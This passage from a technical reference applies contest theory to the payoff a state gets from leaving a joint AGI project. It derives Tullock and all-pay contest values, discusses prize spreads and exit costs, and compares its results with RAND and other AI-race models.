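All of this assumes that the stronger state's advantage is a lower cost of effort. Häfner and Nöldeke instead use the weighted contest success function, with weights that don't change with r. Two equally efficient states then put in the same effort, and the chance of winning depends only on the weights. A favorite with twice the underdog's weight wins two times in three at any r. Its contest value falls from 0.556 at r = 0.5 to 0.444 at r = 1, because a higher r now only raises its spending.

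The cost ratio is the best way to model cheaper chips or electricity. A fixed weight may be better for an advantage that doesn't depend on current spending, such as a stock of earlier research. A modeler who isn't sure which kind of advantage a state has should be careful about concluding that a more decisive race would help it.

### Where the formulas stop

Since g cannot be negative in equilibrium, the weaker state's formula requires r to be at most 1 + k. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) expresses the same requirement as a minimum chance of winning, which is (r − 1)/r for any contestant who makes an effort. At r = 1.5, that minimum is one in three. With n equal states, each has a 1/n chance of winning, so r can be at most n/(n − 1).

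Nti established a necessary and sufficient condition for a unique pure-strategy equilibrium between two unequal players. Sahm writes it as r ≤ 1 + k, with a ratio of valuations in place of the cost ratio. Because k depends on r, the highest valid r has to be found by trial and error. It is 2 when the states are equally efficient, about 1.38 when one is twice as efficient as the other, and about 1.19 when one is four times as efficient. Above this limit, at least one state has to randomize its budget, and a different solution applies.

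With two states the limit is always above 1, so the formulas hold for any r up to 1. Jia and colleagues note that modelers often keep r in that range to ensure that an equilibrium exists. This technical convenience isn't evidence about how AGI research works.

The first-order condition isn't enough to find the limit. When r is above 1, the return on each extra unit of effort rises at first and then falls. The condition gives the best positive budget, but spending nothing may be better still. Häfner and Nöldeke prove that checking this one alternative is enough.

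When r is below the limit, each state has a single value of g. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) shows that if a contest has a pure equilibrium in which each player would do strictly worse by choosing differently, that equilibrium is the only one. The result also means that the contestants cannot collude to reduce their efforts. A modeler therefore cannot make leaving look better by assuming that the leaver and its rival would agree to spend less, unless something outside the contest enforces the agreement.

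The limit on r is lower when a race has several fronts. Fan and colleagues model two players who compete in several contests at once, such as rival firms developing several technologies, with a prize that depends on how many each wins. With three or four fronts, r on each front must be at most one half to guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium for every cost ratio and every prize rule in their model that treats the players alike. With five or six, it must be at most one third. If the rule may favor one player, the limit falls to one divided by the number of fronts.

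Having several fronts also makes the race as a whole more decisive. Suppose there are three fronts, r is 0.5 on each, one state is twice as efficient as the other, and the prize goes to whoever wins at least two. Fan and colleagues' formulas give the stronger state a 59% chance of winning each front and a 63% chance of winning the race. The contest values are 0.451 for the stronger state and 0.196 for the weaker one, close to those of a single race with an r of 0.75. An r that describes competition in one technology may therefore be too low for the race to AGI.

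Economists have mistakenly used the formulas outside the range where they hold. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, discuss an experiment in which two players competed for a prize of $8 with r = 3. The experimenters, Millner and Pratt, used the first-order condition to predict that each player would spend $6, for a total of 150% of the prize. But if both players spent $6, each would expect to lose $2 and would do better to stay out. Baye and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of the two-player game, total spending is on average no more than the value of the prize.

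The mistake is harder to spot when the states are unequal. Suppose one state is twice as efficient as the other and r is 1.6. The formula gives the weaker state a contest value of −0.05, so that state would not spend what the formula assumes. The stronger state's value of 0.45 is therefore also wrong, even though it looks reasonable and is close to its value at r = 1. A modeler interested only in a strong state's decision to leave still has to calculate the weaker rival's payoff.

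## Solving for the solo payoff when the leader almost always wins

When r exceeds 1 + k, where k = ρ^r, g has a different solution. The all-pay contest, where r is infinite, is the easiest place to start because solving it first makes the intermediate values of r simpler.

### Why neither state can settle on a budget

Suppose A and B are equally efficient, the prize spread is 80 and the bigger spender always wins. If B plans to spend 20, A can spend 21, win for certain and end up 59 above the loser's prize. B, expecting this, would spend 22. The budgets climb until they get close to 80, where winning is hardly worth its cost and a state that expects its rival to spend more does better to spend nothing. But if one state spends nothing, its rival would cut its own budget to almost zero, and the first state could then win cheaply after all. Equal budgets don't last either, because a state could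 turn an even chance into a certain win by spending slightly more.

So no pair of fixed budgets is a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each state chooses its budget at random, with set probabilities. Every budget a state might choose must give it the same expected payoff, because otherwise it would stop choosing the worse ones.

For two equals, the solution is for each to pick a budget at random between 0 and 80, with every amount equally likely. If B does so, a budget of 20 gives A a one-in-four chance of winning 80, which is worth the 20 that A spent. A budget of 60 gives a three-in-four chance, worth 60. Whatever A spends, it expects to end up with only the loser's prize, so g is 0. Each state spends 40 on average, so together they spend an average of 80, which is the whole spread.

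This describes a government's behavior even if the government doesn't choose its spending at random, as long as its rival can't predict what it will spend. That is plausible for a secret research program.

### Unequal states

The solution for unequal contestants goes back to Hillman and Riley's *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (1989), which studied lobbying by groups that value the same political favor differently. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries worked out the full set of equilibria in *The all-pay auction with complete information* (1996). Their results also cover differences in cost, because only a state's cost relative to the value it places on winning matters, as in a Tullock contest.

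To get the payoffs, we set the prize spread at 1 and measure effort in units that cost the weaker state 1 and the stronger state ρ. The weaker state will never put in more than 1 unit, since that would cost it more than winning is worth. The stronger state can therefore guarantee a win by putting in slightly more than 1 unit, at a cost of about ρ, so it can always count on a payoff of about 1 − ρ.

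In equilibrium it gets exactly that. The stronger state picks an effort between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The weaker state stays out with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise also picks an effort between 0 and 1. If the weaker state puts in x, it wins with probability x and pays x, which leaves it with nothing. If the stronger state puts in x, it wins with probability (1 − ρ) + ρx and pays ρx, which leaves it with 1 − ρ whatever x is. So

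g for the stronger state = 1 − ρ

g for the weaker state = 0

With a spread of 80 and a state that is twice as efficient as its rival, the stronger state spends between 0 and 40. The weaker state stays out half the time and otherwise spends up to 80. Each spends 20 on average. The stronger state wins 75% of the time, and its expected payoff is 40 above the loser's prize.

The higher effort always wins, but the stronger state still loses one race in four because it doesn't always put in the higher effort. The extra effort needed to guarantee victory would cancel out the gain. The stronger state's chance of winning is 1 − ρ/2, so even a state four times as efficient as its rival loses one time in eight.

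On average, the two states together spend a fraction ρ of the spread. They spend all of it when they are equally efficient, but only a quarter when one is four times as efficient as the other. Hillman and Riley used this kind of inequality between contestants to explain why so few groups actively compete for political favors and why those that do spend so little compared with what is at stake.

Extra rivals matter less here than in a Tullock contest with a low r. According to Baye and colleagues, if three or more states all differ in strength, only the strongest two spend anything, and the strongest gets a payoff of 1 − ρ, with ρ measured against the runner-up. If several states tie for second in strength, there is more than one equilibrium, and any number of the tied states may take part. Total spending depends on how many do, but the payoffs stay the same. If three or more states tie for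 first in strength, every state's payoff is zero.

### Visible budgets and head starts

The random budgets depend on each state choosing without seeing its rival's choice. If the weaker state instead has to commit first and in public, the stronger state could beat any budget its rival could manage. The weaker state therefore stays out, and the stronger one wins with almost no effort, so its g is close to 1. If the stronger state has to commit first, it must put in an effort of 1 to keep its rival out, and its g is again 1 − ρ. Both results are this reference's own calculations. The first case resembles the patent race in which a follower gives up as soon as it can see it is behind. An all-pay contest with hidden budgets is only a rough substitute for that race, and it gives a state with a small lead a much lower payoff than the race does.

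An advantage may also come from work already done. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) gives a general formula for payoffs when contestants differ in their technology, cost of capital or earlier investments. The reasoning above is enough to solve a simple case. If A and B are equally efficient, the spread is 80 and A's past research is worth 20 of spending, A can guarantee a win by spending 60. That leaves A 20 above the loser's prize, so its g is 0.25, and B's is 0.

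### Why an r of 2 is decisive enough

The all-pay contest can still model a race to AGI, even though such a race would surely leave something to chance. A Tullock contest has the same payoffs as an all-pay contest whenever r is 2 or higher, and at r = 2 a state that puts in 10% more effort than its rival wins only 55% of the time.

This is easy to check at r = 2 with the spread of 80 and the state that is twice as efficient. In equilibrium that state spends 20, while its rival spends nothing half the time and 40 the other half. The rival's 40 buys the same effort as the stronger state's 20, so when both compete they have equal chances, and the rival gets back on average what it spent. Overall, the stronger state wins three times in four. The odds, average budgets and payoffs all match those of the all-pay contest.

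When r is above 2, the stronger state has to randomize as well, and for a long time economists had only conjectures about what an equilibrium would look like. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) solved the problem for equally strong players by allowing only whole-number budgets. The contest then has a finite number of possible outcomes, so a theorem of John Nash guarantees that an equilibrium exists. For example, with r = 3 and a prize of 3 units, each player spends nothing with probability 1/7, 1 unit with probability 3/7 and 2 units with probability 3/7. Each player's expected payoff is 3/14 of a unit.

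That small gain comes only from the coarse steps. Baye and colleagues proved that when the prize is worth Q steps and both players follow the same strategy, their combined spending averages at least 1 − 2/Q of the prize. With 80 steps, that is 97.5%. As the steps get finer, combined spending approaches the full value of the prize, so g for equals falls to 0, as in the all-pay contest.

Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, extended the result to contestants who value the prize differently and to a class of contest success functions. They showed that one equilibrium has the all-pay payoffs, but did not rule out other equilibria with different payoffs. Ewerhart, in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction*, gave conditions under which every equilibrium has the same payoffs as the all-pay contest. According to Sahm's summary of the literature,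 this holds for two unequal players in a Tullock contest whenever r is above 2. The stronger player's chance of winning rises with r until r reaches 2, then stays constant.

A modeler who is confident that r is at least 2 therefore doesn't need to estimate it, because leaving has the same value whether r is 3 or 300.

### The range in between

When r lies between 1 + k and 2, the stronger state has a fixed budget, and the weaker state either stays out or competes with its own fixed budget. *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests* (Wang 2010) constructs equilibria for two contestants of unequal ability at every positive r. A short calculation, made here independently of Wang's, also gives the stronger state's payoff. The spread is again 1, a unit of effort costs the weaker state 1 and the stronger state ρ, and q is the weaker state's chance of winning when it competes.

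1. The weaker state must be indifferent between competing and staying out, which is worth 0. When it competes, its spending therefore equals q.
2. By the spending rule for a Tullock contest, its spending also equals r × q(1 − q). Both can be true only if q = (r − 1)/r.
3. The weaker state's odds of winning are then r − 1 to 1. Since the odds are the ratio of efforts to the power r, the stronger state's effort is q/(r − 1)^(1/r). Multiplying by ρ gives its spending, which simplifies to (ρ/r)(r − 1)^((r−1)/r).
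4. The spending rule applies to the stronger state too, except that extra effort helps it only when the weaker state competes. If that happens with probability π, the stronger state spends π × r × q(1 − q), which equals πq by step 2. But πq is also its chance of losing.

The stronger state therefore gives up the same amount twice, once as spending and once as the risk of defeat:

g for the stronger state = 1 − (2ρ/r)(r − 1)^((r−1)/r)

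g for the weaker state = 0

At r = 2 the formula gives 1 − ρ, as it should, and at r = 1 + k it agrees with the formula for lower values of r. It also corrects the earlier example of a state twice as efficient as its rival in a race with r = 1.6. The weaker state competes only about 69% of the time and gets 0 instead of −0.05, while the stronger one gets 0.48 instead of 0.45.

Sahm reports that Wang proved total effort falls as r rises through this range. The weaker state gets nothing here, so the stronger state gains whatever the two don't spend, and its g goes up.

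### How decisiveness changes the value of leaving

The three sets of formulas together cover every value of r. The table gives g for the stronger state, or for either state if the two are equally strong.

| Cost ratio ρ | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equals) | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5 (twice as efficient) | 0.464 | 0.444 | 0.471 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 (four times as efficient) | 0.556 | 0.640 | 0.735 | 0.750 |

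When two states are equally matched, leaving is worth less to each of them as the contest becomes more decisive. If the winner's prize is 100 and the loser's is 20, the payoff from leaving falls to 20 for each state once the decisiveness parameter r reaches 2. Each would do just as well by taking the loser's prize without racing.

For a state that is twice as efficient as its rival, r has little effect on the value of leaving. The state's g falls from 0.5 in a race of pure luck to a low of about 0.44, then returns to 0.5 by the time r is 2, so leaving is always worth between 55 and 60. A government in this position and its advisers can therefore agree on what leaving is worth even if they disagree about how AGI research works.

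A state with a four-to-one advantage gains from a decisive race. Leaving is worth 64 to it at r = 0.5 and 80 when r is 2 or more, while its rival's g falls from 0.22 to 0.

A decisive race also makes small differences in efficiency more important. At r = 1, a state whose costs are 10% below its rival's has a g of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for states with equal costs. In an all-pay contest, its g is 0.10, compared with 0 for states with equal costs. A government that believes its costs are 20% lower than its rival's, when they are really 20% higher, would expect leaving to be worth 36 but would get 20.

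For the same reason, a chip embargo can hurt a leaver badly if it is ahead of its rival, and not at all if it isn't. Suppose the embargo doubles the leaver's costs. If the leaver was twice as efficient as its rival, the value of leaving falls from 60 to 20 in an all-pay contest, but only from 56 to 40 at r = 1. If the two were equally efficient, the embargo doesn't lower the leaver's payoff in the all-pay contest and only makes the race more profitable for the rival.

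The results above apply to an advantage in costs. If the advantage is instead a fixed weight in the contest success function, payoffs keep changing above r = 2. A weight of w has the same effect as a cost ratio of (1/w)^(1/r), which gets closer to 1 as r rises. A favorite with twice its rival's weight has a g of 0.29 at r = 2 and 0.16 at r = 4, and at very high r it does no better than if the two had equal weights.

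### A race that only one team enters

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri have applied contest theory to AGI, building on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. They call their model an all-pay contest and conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part. This resembles the all-pay result that weak states stay out, but it has a different cause.

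In their model, two teams invest x₁ and x₂ in research, and

Team 1's chance of winning = a₁x₁ / (b₁ + x₁ + x₂)

Here a₁, which is at most 1, is the highest chance of success that team 1's technology allows, however much the team invests. The research difficulty for team 1 is b₁, and a high b₁ keeps the team's chance below a₁ even without a rival. Team 2 has the same formula with its own a and b. Both teams may fail.

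This is not an all-pay contest as defined here, because the team that invests less can still win. With a = 1 and b = 0 for both teams, it is the simple lottery, a Tullock contest with r = 1. Naudé and Dimitri use "all-pay" in the looser sense that even the losers use up what they invest, which is true of every contest in this reference.

The teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model also have an unusual objective, which is to maximize their chance of winning while expecting at least to break even. Each team therefore keeps investing until its expected profit is zero. If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs c, this happens when total investment by both teams equals a/c − b, which Naudé and Dimitri call the team's competition coefficient. The team with the higher coefficient invests that amount, and the other stays out because it would expect a loss at that total. If the coefficients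 are equal, any division of the total between the teams is an equilibrium. The same logic holds for any number of teams.

An invented example shows how much depends on the teams' objective. Suppose the prize is 100, a unit of investment costs 1, and b is 10 for both teams, with a at 0.5 for team 1 and 0.4 for team 2. The coefficients are then 40 and 30. Team 1 invests 40 and has a 40% chance of building AGI, so it exactly breaks even, and team 2 invests nothing. If both teams instead maximize expected profit, as the states in the exit inequality do, and nothing else changes, team 1 invests about 12 and team 2 about 8, and both expect a profit.

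Naudé and Dimitri consider a race in which only the stronger team maximizes profit. That team then invests less, which may give the weaker team a better chance of winning. With the same numbers, team 1 invests 8 and team 2 invests 22, so team 2 is more than twice as likely to win as team 1, despite its worse technology.

The exclusion of weaker teams therefore comes from the objective, not the contest. Naudé and Dimitri infer that the number of teams racing for AGI will never be very large, citing the dominance of Amazon, IBM and Google in American machine-learning patents. This is weak support because the model, taken literally, predicts a single team unless several have exactly the same coefficient, and an ordinary contest between unequal firms would also have a few large players.

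If a government cares about winning above all else, the exit inequality can represent that with a large prize spread, which still lets the government weigh victory against its cost. Naudé and Dimitri's objective has no such trade-off. The team that enters expects no profit, and a member of a joint project that cared only about its chance of winning would leave whenever it could break even, however large a share the others offered.

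The objective also affects their policy advice. They propose a tax on AGI that is higher for less friendly systems. The tax lowers a team's coefficient and, if high enough, keeps the team from investing at all. In the example, a tax of 80% would keep team 1 out. The tax would also work on profit-maximizing teams. Their other main proposal is a second prize for advanced AI that falls short of AGI, which governments could offer by buying such systems. It would lead the strongest team to invest more and might make the others drop out. If the second prize is worth 20 and team 1's best possible chance of winning only that prize is 0.5, team 1's investment rises from 40 to 50 and its chance of building AGI rises from 40% to about 42%. If both teams instead maximize profit and can compete for the second prize on the same terms, neither drops out and both invest more.

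This second prize differs from the loser's prize, L. A team has to do research to win the second prize, and both teams can win it, so it encourages spending. A state gets L when its rival builds AGI, whether or not the state made any effort itself. Raising L while W stays the same narrows the prize spread, so both states spend less.

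## Setting what the winner and the loser receive

To turn the contest value g into a payoff, a modeler has to decide what the winner and the loser of a race to AGI receive.

The prize spread, W − L, is how much more a state gets from winning than from losing, while decisiveness is how reliably a lead produces a win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models them separately for two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause. One parameter sets how much worse off the loser is than the winner, and another sets how easily luck can override a lead in capability. (The paper calls the first parameter W, but it corresponds to the spread here, not to the winner's prize.) With the spread at its maximum and little luck, a state joins an equally capable rival in pausing only if it thinks losing control of the technology would be at least 1.6 times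 as bad as a safe win would be good. Either cutting the spread by 30% or doubling the luck parameter lowers that threshold to about 0.8. An observer who saw only that states had become more willing to pause therefore could not tell which parameter had changed.

### What goes into each prize

Abraham and colleagues list four gains for the country that builds AGI first: influence over standards, access to new markets, strategic leverage and military advantage. The country that comes second gets what it can earn by adopting the technology. A fuller account has to include what the winner might do to the loser.

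| Source of value | Effect on W | Effect on L |
|---|---|---|
| Economic gains | Adds profits from new markets and from setting standards | Adds growth from using AGI later or at a higher price |
| Military advantage | Adds security and bargaining power | Subtracts the security that the loser gives up |
| Access to the winner's technology | Adds license fees but shortens the winner's monopoly | Adds whatever the loser can buy, copy or steal |
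| Coercion by the winner | Adds the concessions that the winner extracts | Subtracts those concessions and the cost of resisting |

Coercion is the hardest of these to value, and its value depends heavily on who the loser is. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will neither make a first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power reliable nor provide a perfect defense against such a power. He concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade one. If Fearon is right, L has a floor for a member with nuclear weapons, but not for a member that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, so two members of the same project may need quite different values of L.

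W is the average value of the outcomes that could follow from coming first, weighted by their probabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the first state to build AGI may be less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage than it seems. Suppose that such an advantage would be worth 100 and an ordinary commercial lead 60, and that the first state has a 30% chance of gaining the advantage and otherwise gains only the commercial lead. W is then 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72, whereas setting W at 100 would assume that the first state always gains a decisive advantage.

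The figures should be the ones the government believes, since it will act on those. They should leave out anything the state would receive whether it stayed, won or lost, and measure all three outcomes from the same starting point. If J is the improvement over today's situation, L is negative for a loser that ends up worse off than today. The formulas still work when L is negative, but they fail if L is greater than W, because no state would then try to win. Abraham and colleagues consider such a second-mover advantage plausible, since a lagging country can benefit from the leader's efforts.

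### Prizes that add up to the joint value

The simplest case has two states and prizes that together equal the value of the joint project. Let J be 1, so that W + L = 1. A race then changes who gets the benefits of AGI but not how large they are, apart from what the states spend on racing. L is half of what remains after subtracting the spread from 1, and the payoff from leaving, L + (W − L)g, becomes

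Solo payoff = 1/2 + (W − L)(g − 1/2)

A wider spread therefore makes leaving more attractive to a state whose g exceeds one half and less attractive to every other state. The table shows the solo payoff at r = 1 when the two states are equally efficient and when one is four times as efficient as the other.

| Prizes | Spread | Equal state | Stronger state | Weaker state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 0.6, L = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
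| W = 0.9, L = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

Two equal states that each hold half of the project do better by staying, and high stakes strengthen their reasons to stay. Between equals, a wider gap between what the winner and the loser receive adds as much to the gain from winning as to the loss from losing, so the average prize doesn't change, but both states spend more on the contest. This contradicts the common view that a bigger prize for coming first must break up a joint project.

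A state with a share of one half should leave only if g is above one half. Setting the formulas for g equal to one half gives the cost ratio below which leaving is better than staying.

| r | Largest ρ at which exit pays | Efficiency advantage needed | Chance of winning at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 2.6 times | 62% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 2.4 times | 71% |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 2.1 times | 75% |
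| 2 or more | 0.50 | 2 times | 75% |

So the leaver must be at least twice as efficient as its rival, however decisive the race is. Even a state with a 60% chance of winning should stay at every value of r in the table, because by leaving it would give up a guaranteed half of the prize for a gamble, and would also have to spend resources on the race.

The advantage the state needs falls as r rises only because it is an advantage in costs. If the advantage is instead a fixed weight in the contest success function, the weight the state needs rises with r, from 1.6 at r = 0.5 to 2.4 at r = 1 and 4 at r = 2.

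### The cost of leaving

The spread between the winner's and loser's prizes doesn't affect which states would leave an equal split, but it does affect how much they gain by leaving. A state that is 2.5 times as efficient as its rival has a g of 0.51 at r = 1. Even with the widest spread, where the winner receives 1 and the loser receives 0, this state gains only 0.01 by leaving, so a small penalty would keep it in the project.

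Let d be the cost of leaving, which the state pays whether it wins or loses. With an equal share, exit then requires

W − L > d/(g − 1/2)

For a state four times as efficient as its rival, the minimum spread is as follows.

| r | g | Minimum spread if d = 0.05 | Minimum spread if d = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.735 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 2 or more | 0.750 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

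A spread of 1.80 would require a loser's prize of −0.4, which would leave the loser much worse off than if nobody had built AGI. At smaller spreads, a penalty of a tenth of the project's value is enough to keep this state in the project if the race is mostly luck. If the race is very decisive, the same penalty works only when the spread is below 0.40.

Part of d comes from the joint gains that disappear when the project ends. Two states that pool their chips, data and researchers may produce something that neither could produce alone. If the two prizes add up to 0.9 instead of 1, each state's payoff from a race falls by 0.05, so d is half of the shortfall. The cost of running two research programs instead of one is already in g.

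Sanctions also change what the winner and the loser receive, and their effect depends on whether winning ends them. In the earlier example of equal states A and B, with prizes of 100 and 20 and r = 1, a permanent sanction that lowers A's payoff by 10 units reduces the value of leaving from 40 to 30. A trade ban of the same size that A escapes if it wins the race reduces the value of leaving only to about 35, because A has about an even chance of avoiding the loss. The ban also gives A another reason to race hard. Members who want to deter exit should therefore prefer penalties that would persist even if the leaver won, though a state that has just built AGI may be able to escape almost any penalty.

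### When the share is small

A narrow spread between the prizes can also make a state leave. At r = 1, an equal state with a share of only 0.3 and no cost of leaving has a g of 0.25, so leaving is worth 1/2 − (W − L)/4. That is more than 0.3 whenever the spread is below 0.8. With prizes of 0.6 and 0.4, the state leaves because even second place is better than its share. With prizes of 0.95 and 0.05, it stays because leaving is worth only 0.275.

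The cutoff falls as the race becomes more decisive, to 0.53 at r = 1.5 and 0.40 at r = 2 or more. At r = 0.5 the state leaves at any spread up to 1.6. A poor offer is therefore most dangerous to a project when the race would take little effort, chance would largely decide the winner, and the loser would still do well.

This complicates a popular proposal for calming AI races. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. The follower gets a fraction S of its value and the leader gets the rest, so the spread is 1 − 2S. If I is the cost of deploying AGI and π the chance that it is safe, a state rushes to deploy first once AGI is worth more than

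I/((1 − 2S)π)

With a cost of 10 and an 80% chance of safety, this threshold is 12.5 if the follower gets nothing, 25 if it gets a quarter and 62.5 if it gets 40%. The threshold grows without limit as the follower's share, S, approaches one half. Tan therefore supports a windfall clause, a treaty under which the winner shares its gains.

That reasoning holds among states that are going to race anyway, but where a joint project exists, a windfall clause that covers outsiders also insures any member that leaves. The equal member with a share of 0.3 would stay if the spread were 0.9. If a windfall clause cut the spread to 0.5, leaving would be worth 0.375, more than its share, so it would leave. Members can avoid this by restricting the payments to states that don't run a rival program, as Forethought's draft treaty does with the part of the equity it reserves for countries in good standing.

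### When only one prize changes

The two prizes need not add up to J. A government may value being ahead of its rival for its own sake, or a joint project may be slower and more cautious than a race. The solo payoff without the fixed total is easiest to read when written as a weighted average:

Solo payoff = gW + (1 − g)L

Raising the winner's prize W alone now makes leaving more attractive to every state with a g above 0, including weak ones. Suppose two equal states each have half of a project worth 1, and the loser's prize is 0.2. At r = 0.5, each should leave if W is above 1. At r = 1, W must be above 1.4. At r = 2 or more, no W is large enough, because the two states would spend any increase in the prize on trying to win it.

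For equally matched states at r = 1, g is 0.25, so adding a unit to the loser's prize raises the value of leaving three times as much as adding a unit to the winner's prize. For a state without a large advantage, the loser's prize therefore matters more to the decision to leave, although public discussion of an AI race concentrates on what the winner would gain.

If J grows along with the prizes, much of this effect disappears. Suppose AGI is twice as valuable in every use, so that W, L and J all double. Both sides of the exit inequality then double, and no member changes its decision unless leaving carries a fixed penalty, such as a fine, which deters less as the stakes rise. A modeler who raises W should therefore also raise J if the joint project would produce the same additional benefits.

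### The RAND model

The AGI race model by Abraham and colleagues, published by the research organization RAND, has a central condition much like the ones above. In the model, two identical countries each choose, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country at the baseline pace is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic or systemic risk.

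A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country at baseline | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. Two countries at the baseline pace get 60 each. A country that accelerates alone gets 66, and the one it leaves behind gets 34. If both accelerate, each gets 50. Each country therefore does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would prefer 60 to 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

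(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the improvement in a country's chances from accelerating alone, multiplied by the gap between the payoffs. Here the product is 16. If c were 20 instead of 10, a country that accelerated alone would get only 56, and neither would want to accelerate first. Mutual acceleration would remain an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will incur c whatever it does, and accelerating too would improve its odds. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Restraint is stable if each country trusts the other, which is why they emphasize verification so heavily.

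In the repeated version, the countries choose a pace in each of many rounds, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Until it arrives, they earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Let C be a country's return per round when both keep to the baseline pace, and F its return when it accelerates alone. If the countries must stick to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

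((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)(1 − p)/p < C − F

When c is 10, the first bracket equals 6. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, restraint holds as long as its payoff per round is at least about 0.67 higher than that of accelerating alone. If the chance is one in two, the difference has to be at least 6, because interim returns matter less when AGI is closer.

The countries can do better if each can respond to what the other did. Abraham and colleagues examine a strategy in which both keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. If interim returns are the same in every case, restraint requires only that c exceed (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With a one-in-ten chance of AGI per round, the right side is 1.6, far below the cost of 10. The threshold is low because accelerating improves a country's odds for only one round, and AGI probably won't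 arrive in that round. The strategy works only if each country can quickly detect the other's acceleration.

### How it differs from the exit inequality

A and B correspond to W and L. If they add up to 1, a country that accelerates alone expects

1/2 + (A − B)(1/2 − x) − c

This has the same form as the solo payoff with a cost of leaving, with 1 − x in place of g and c in place of d. But 1 − x is a chance of winning, while g is a contest value. In the RAND model, c is the only cost of accelerating, and the odds don't depend on how much either country spends.

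This changes whether a state should leave in the example above. The country that accelerates alone wins 70% of the time, which would justify leaving a joint project if c were small. But in a Tullock contest with r = 1, a state with a 70% chance of winning has a g of 0.49, so it should keep an equal share, worth 0.5, even if leaving carries no penalty. If the two states are equals, the leaver's chance of winning is only 50% once its rival responds, and its g is 0.25.

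Raising the loser's prize also has opposite effects in the two settings. A higher B makes countries in the RAND model less eager to accelerate, while a higher L makes a member of a joint project more eager to leave. In the RAND model, two countries that both choose the baseline pace are still racing, and one of them will still end up with B. Caution therefore doesn't protect a country from a bad second place, and makes it more likely to finish there. The pause studied by Roussel and colleagues doesn't provide that protection either, so the states in their model need a stronger fear of catastrophe before they will pause when the loser's position is worse. A member of a joint project, by contrast, is protected by a promised share, which it gives up by leaving.

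*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a third kind of model, in which cooperation means that nobody builds the technology. Whether a state would break a mutual halt then depends on the value of winning and on the chance and severity of catastrophe. The loser's payoff doesn't affect this decision, because a state can't lose to its rival if it builds alone or if both honor the halt. Anyone who claims that high stakes make cooperation impossible therefore needs to specify what the cooperating states would get. The claim is more plausible for an informal agreement to go slowly than for a project with enforceable shares.

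The cost c also differs from d. Both countries incur c as soon as either accelerates, even if the other did nothing to cause it. The lost joint gains in d also fall on both countries, but sanctions fall only on the one that leaves. A modeler should treat a higher risk of catastrophe separately. The interim returns have a counterpart in a joint project, because members receive useful AI systems before AGI arrives, and a modeler should include the value of these systems in J.

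Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, is more pessimistic about the United States and China. In Root's basic game, mutual cooperation gives the two countries the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs makes the competition worse. Repeated play also makes it worse, whereas in the model by Abraham and colleagues repetition can support restraint. If sabotage is likely after a breakup, both members of a joint project would have to subtract the expected damage from the value of leaving. That would favor staying, provided that membership protects a state from sabotage.

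### Prizes for more than two states

A race among three or more states has a second prize as well as a first and a last. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, found that more unequal prizes always discourage effort when the contestants are equal and their costs are convex, meaning that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. This is compatible with the two-state result that a wider spread raises spending, because the two results concern different changes. In a two-state race with a fixed total, widening the spread takes value from the state in last place. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, give the argument behind Fang and colleagues' result for an all-pay contest in which last place always gets nothing, so inequality rises only when value moves from the middle ranks toward the top.

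Suppose three equal states compete for prizes that add up to 1, and an effort of x costs x². If the winner takes everything, each state's effort averages 0.50. If first and second place get half each, it averages about 0.56. Average spending is one third per state in both cases, because equal competitors in an all-pay contest spend, on average, the full value of the prizes between them. A single large prize makes effort vary more, and because each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, the same average spending produces less effort on average. The result reverses if each additional unit costs less than the last, and if every unit costs the same, the division of the prizes has no effect on average effort.

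In such a race, each of the three states can expect no more than the last-place prize once its effort is subtracted, however the other prizes are divided. A member deciding whether to leave for a decisive race among several equals should therefore compare its share of the joint project with the last-place prize.

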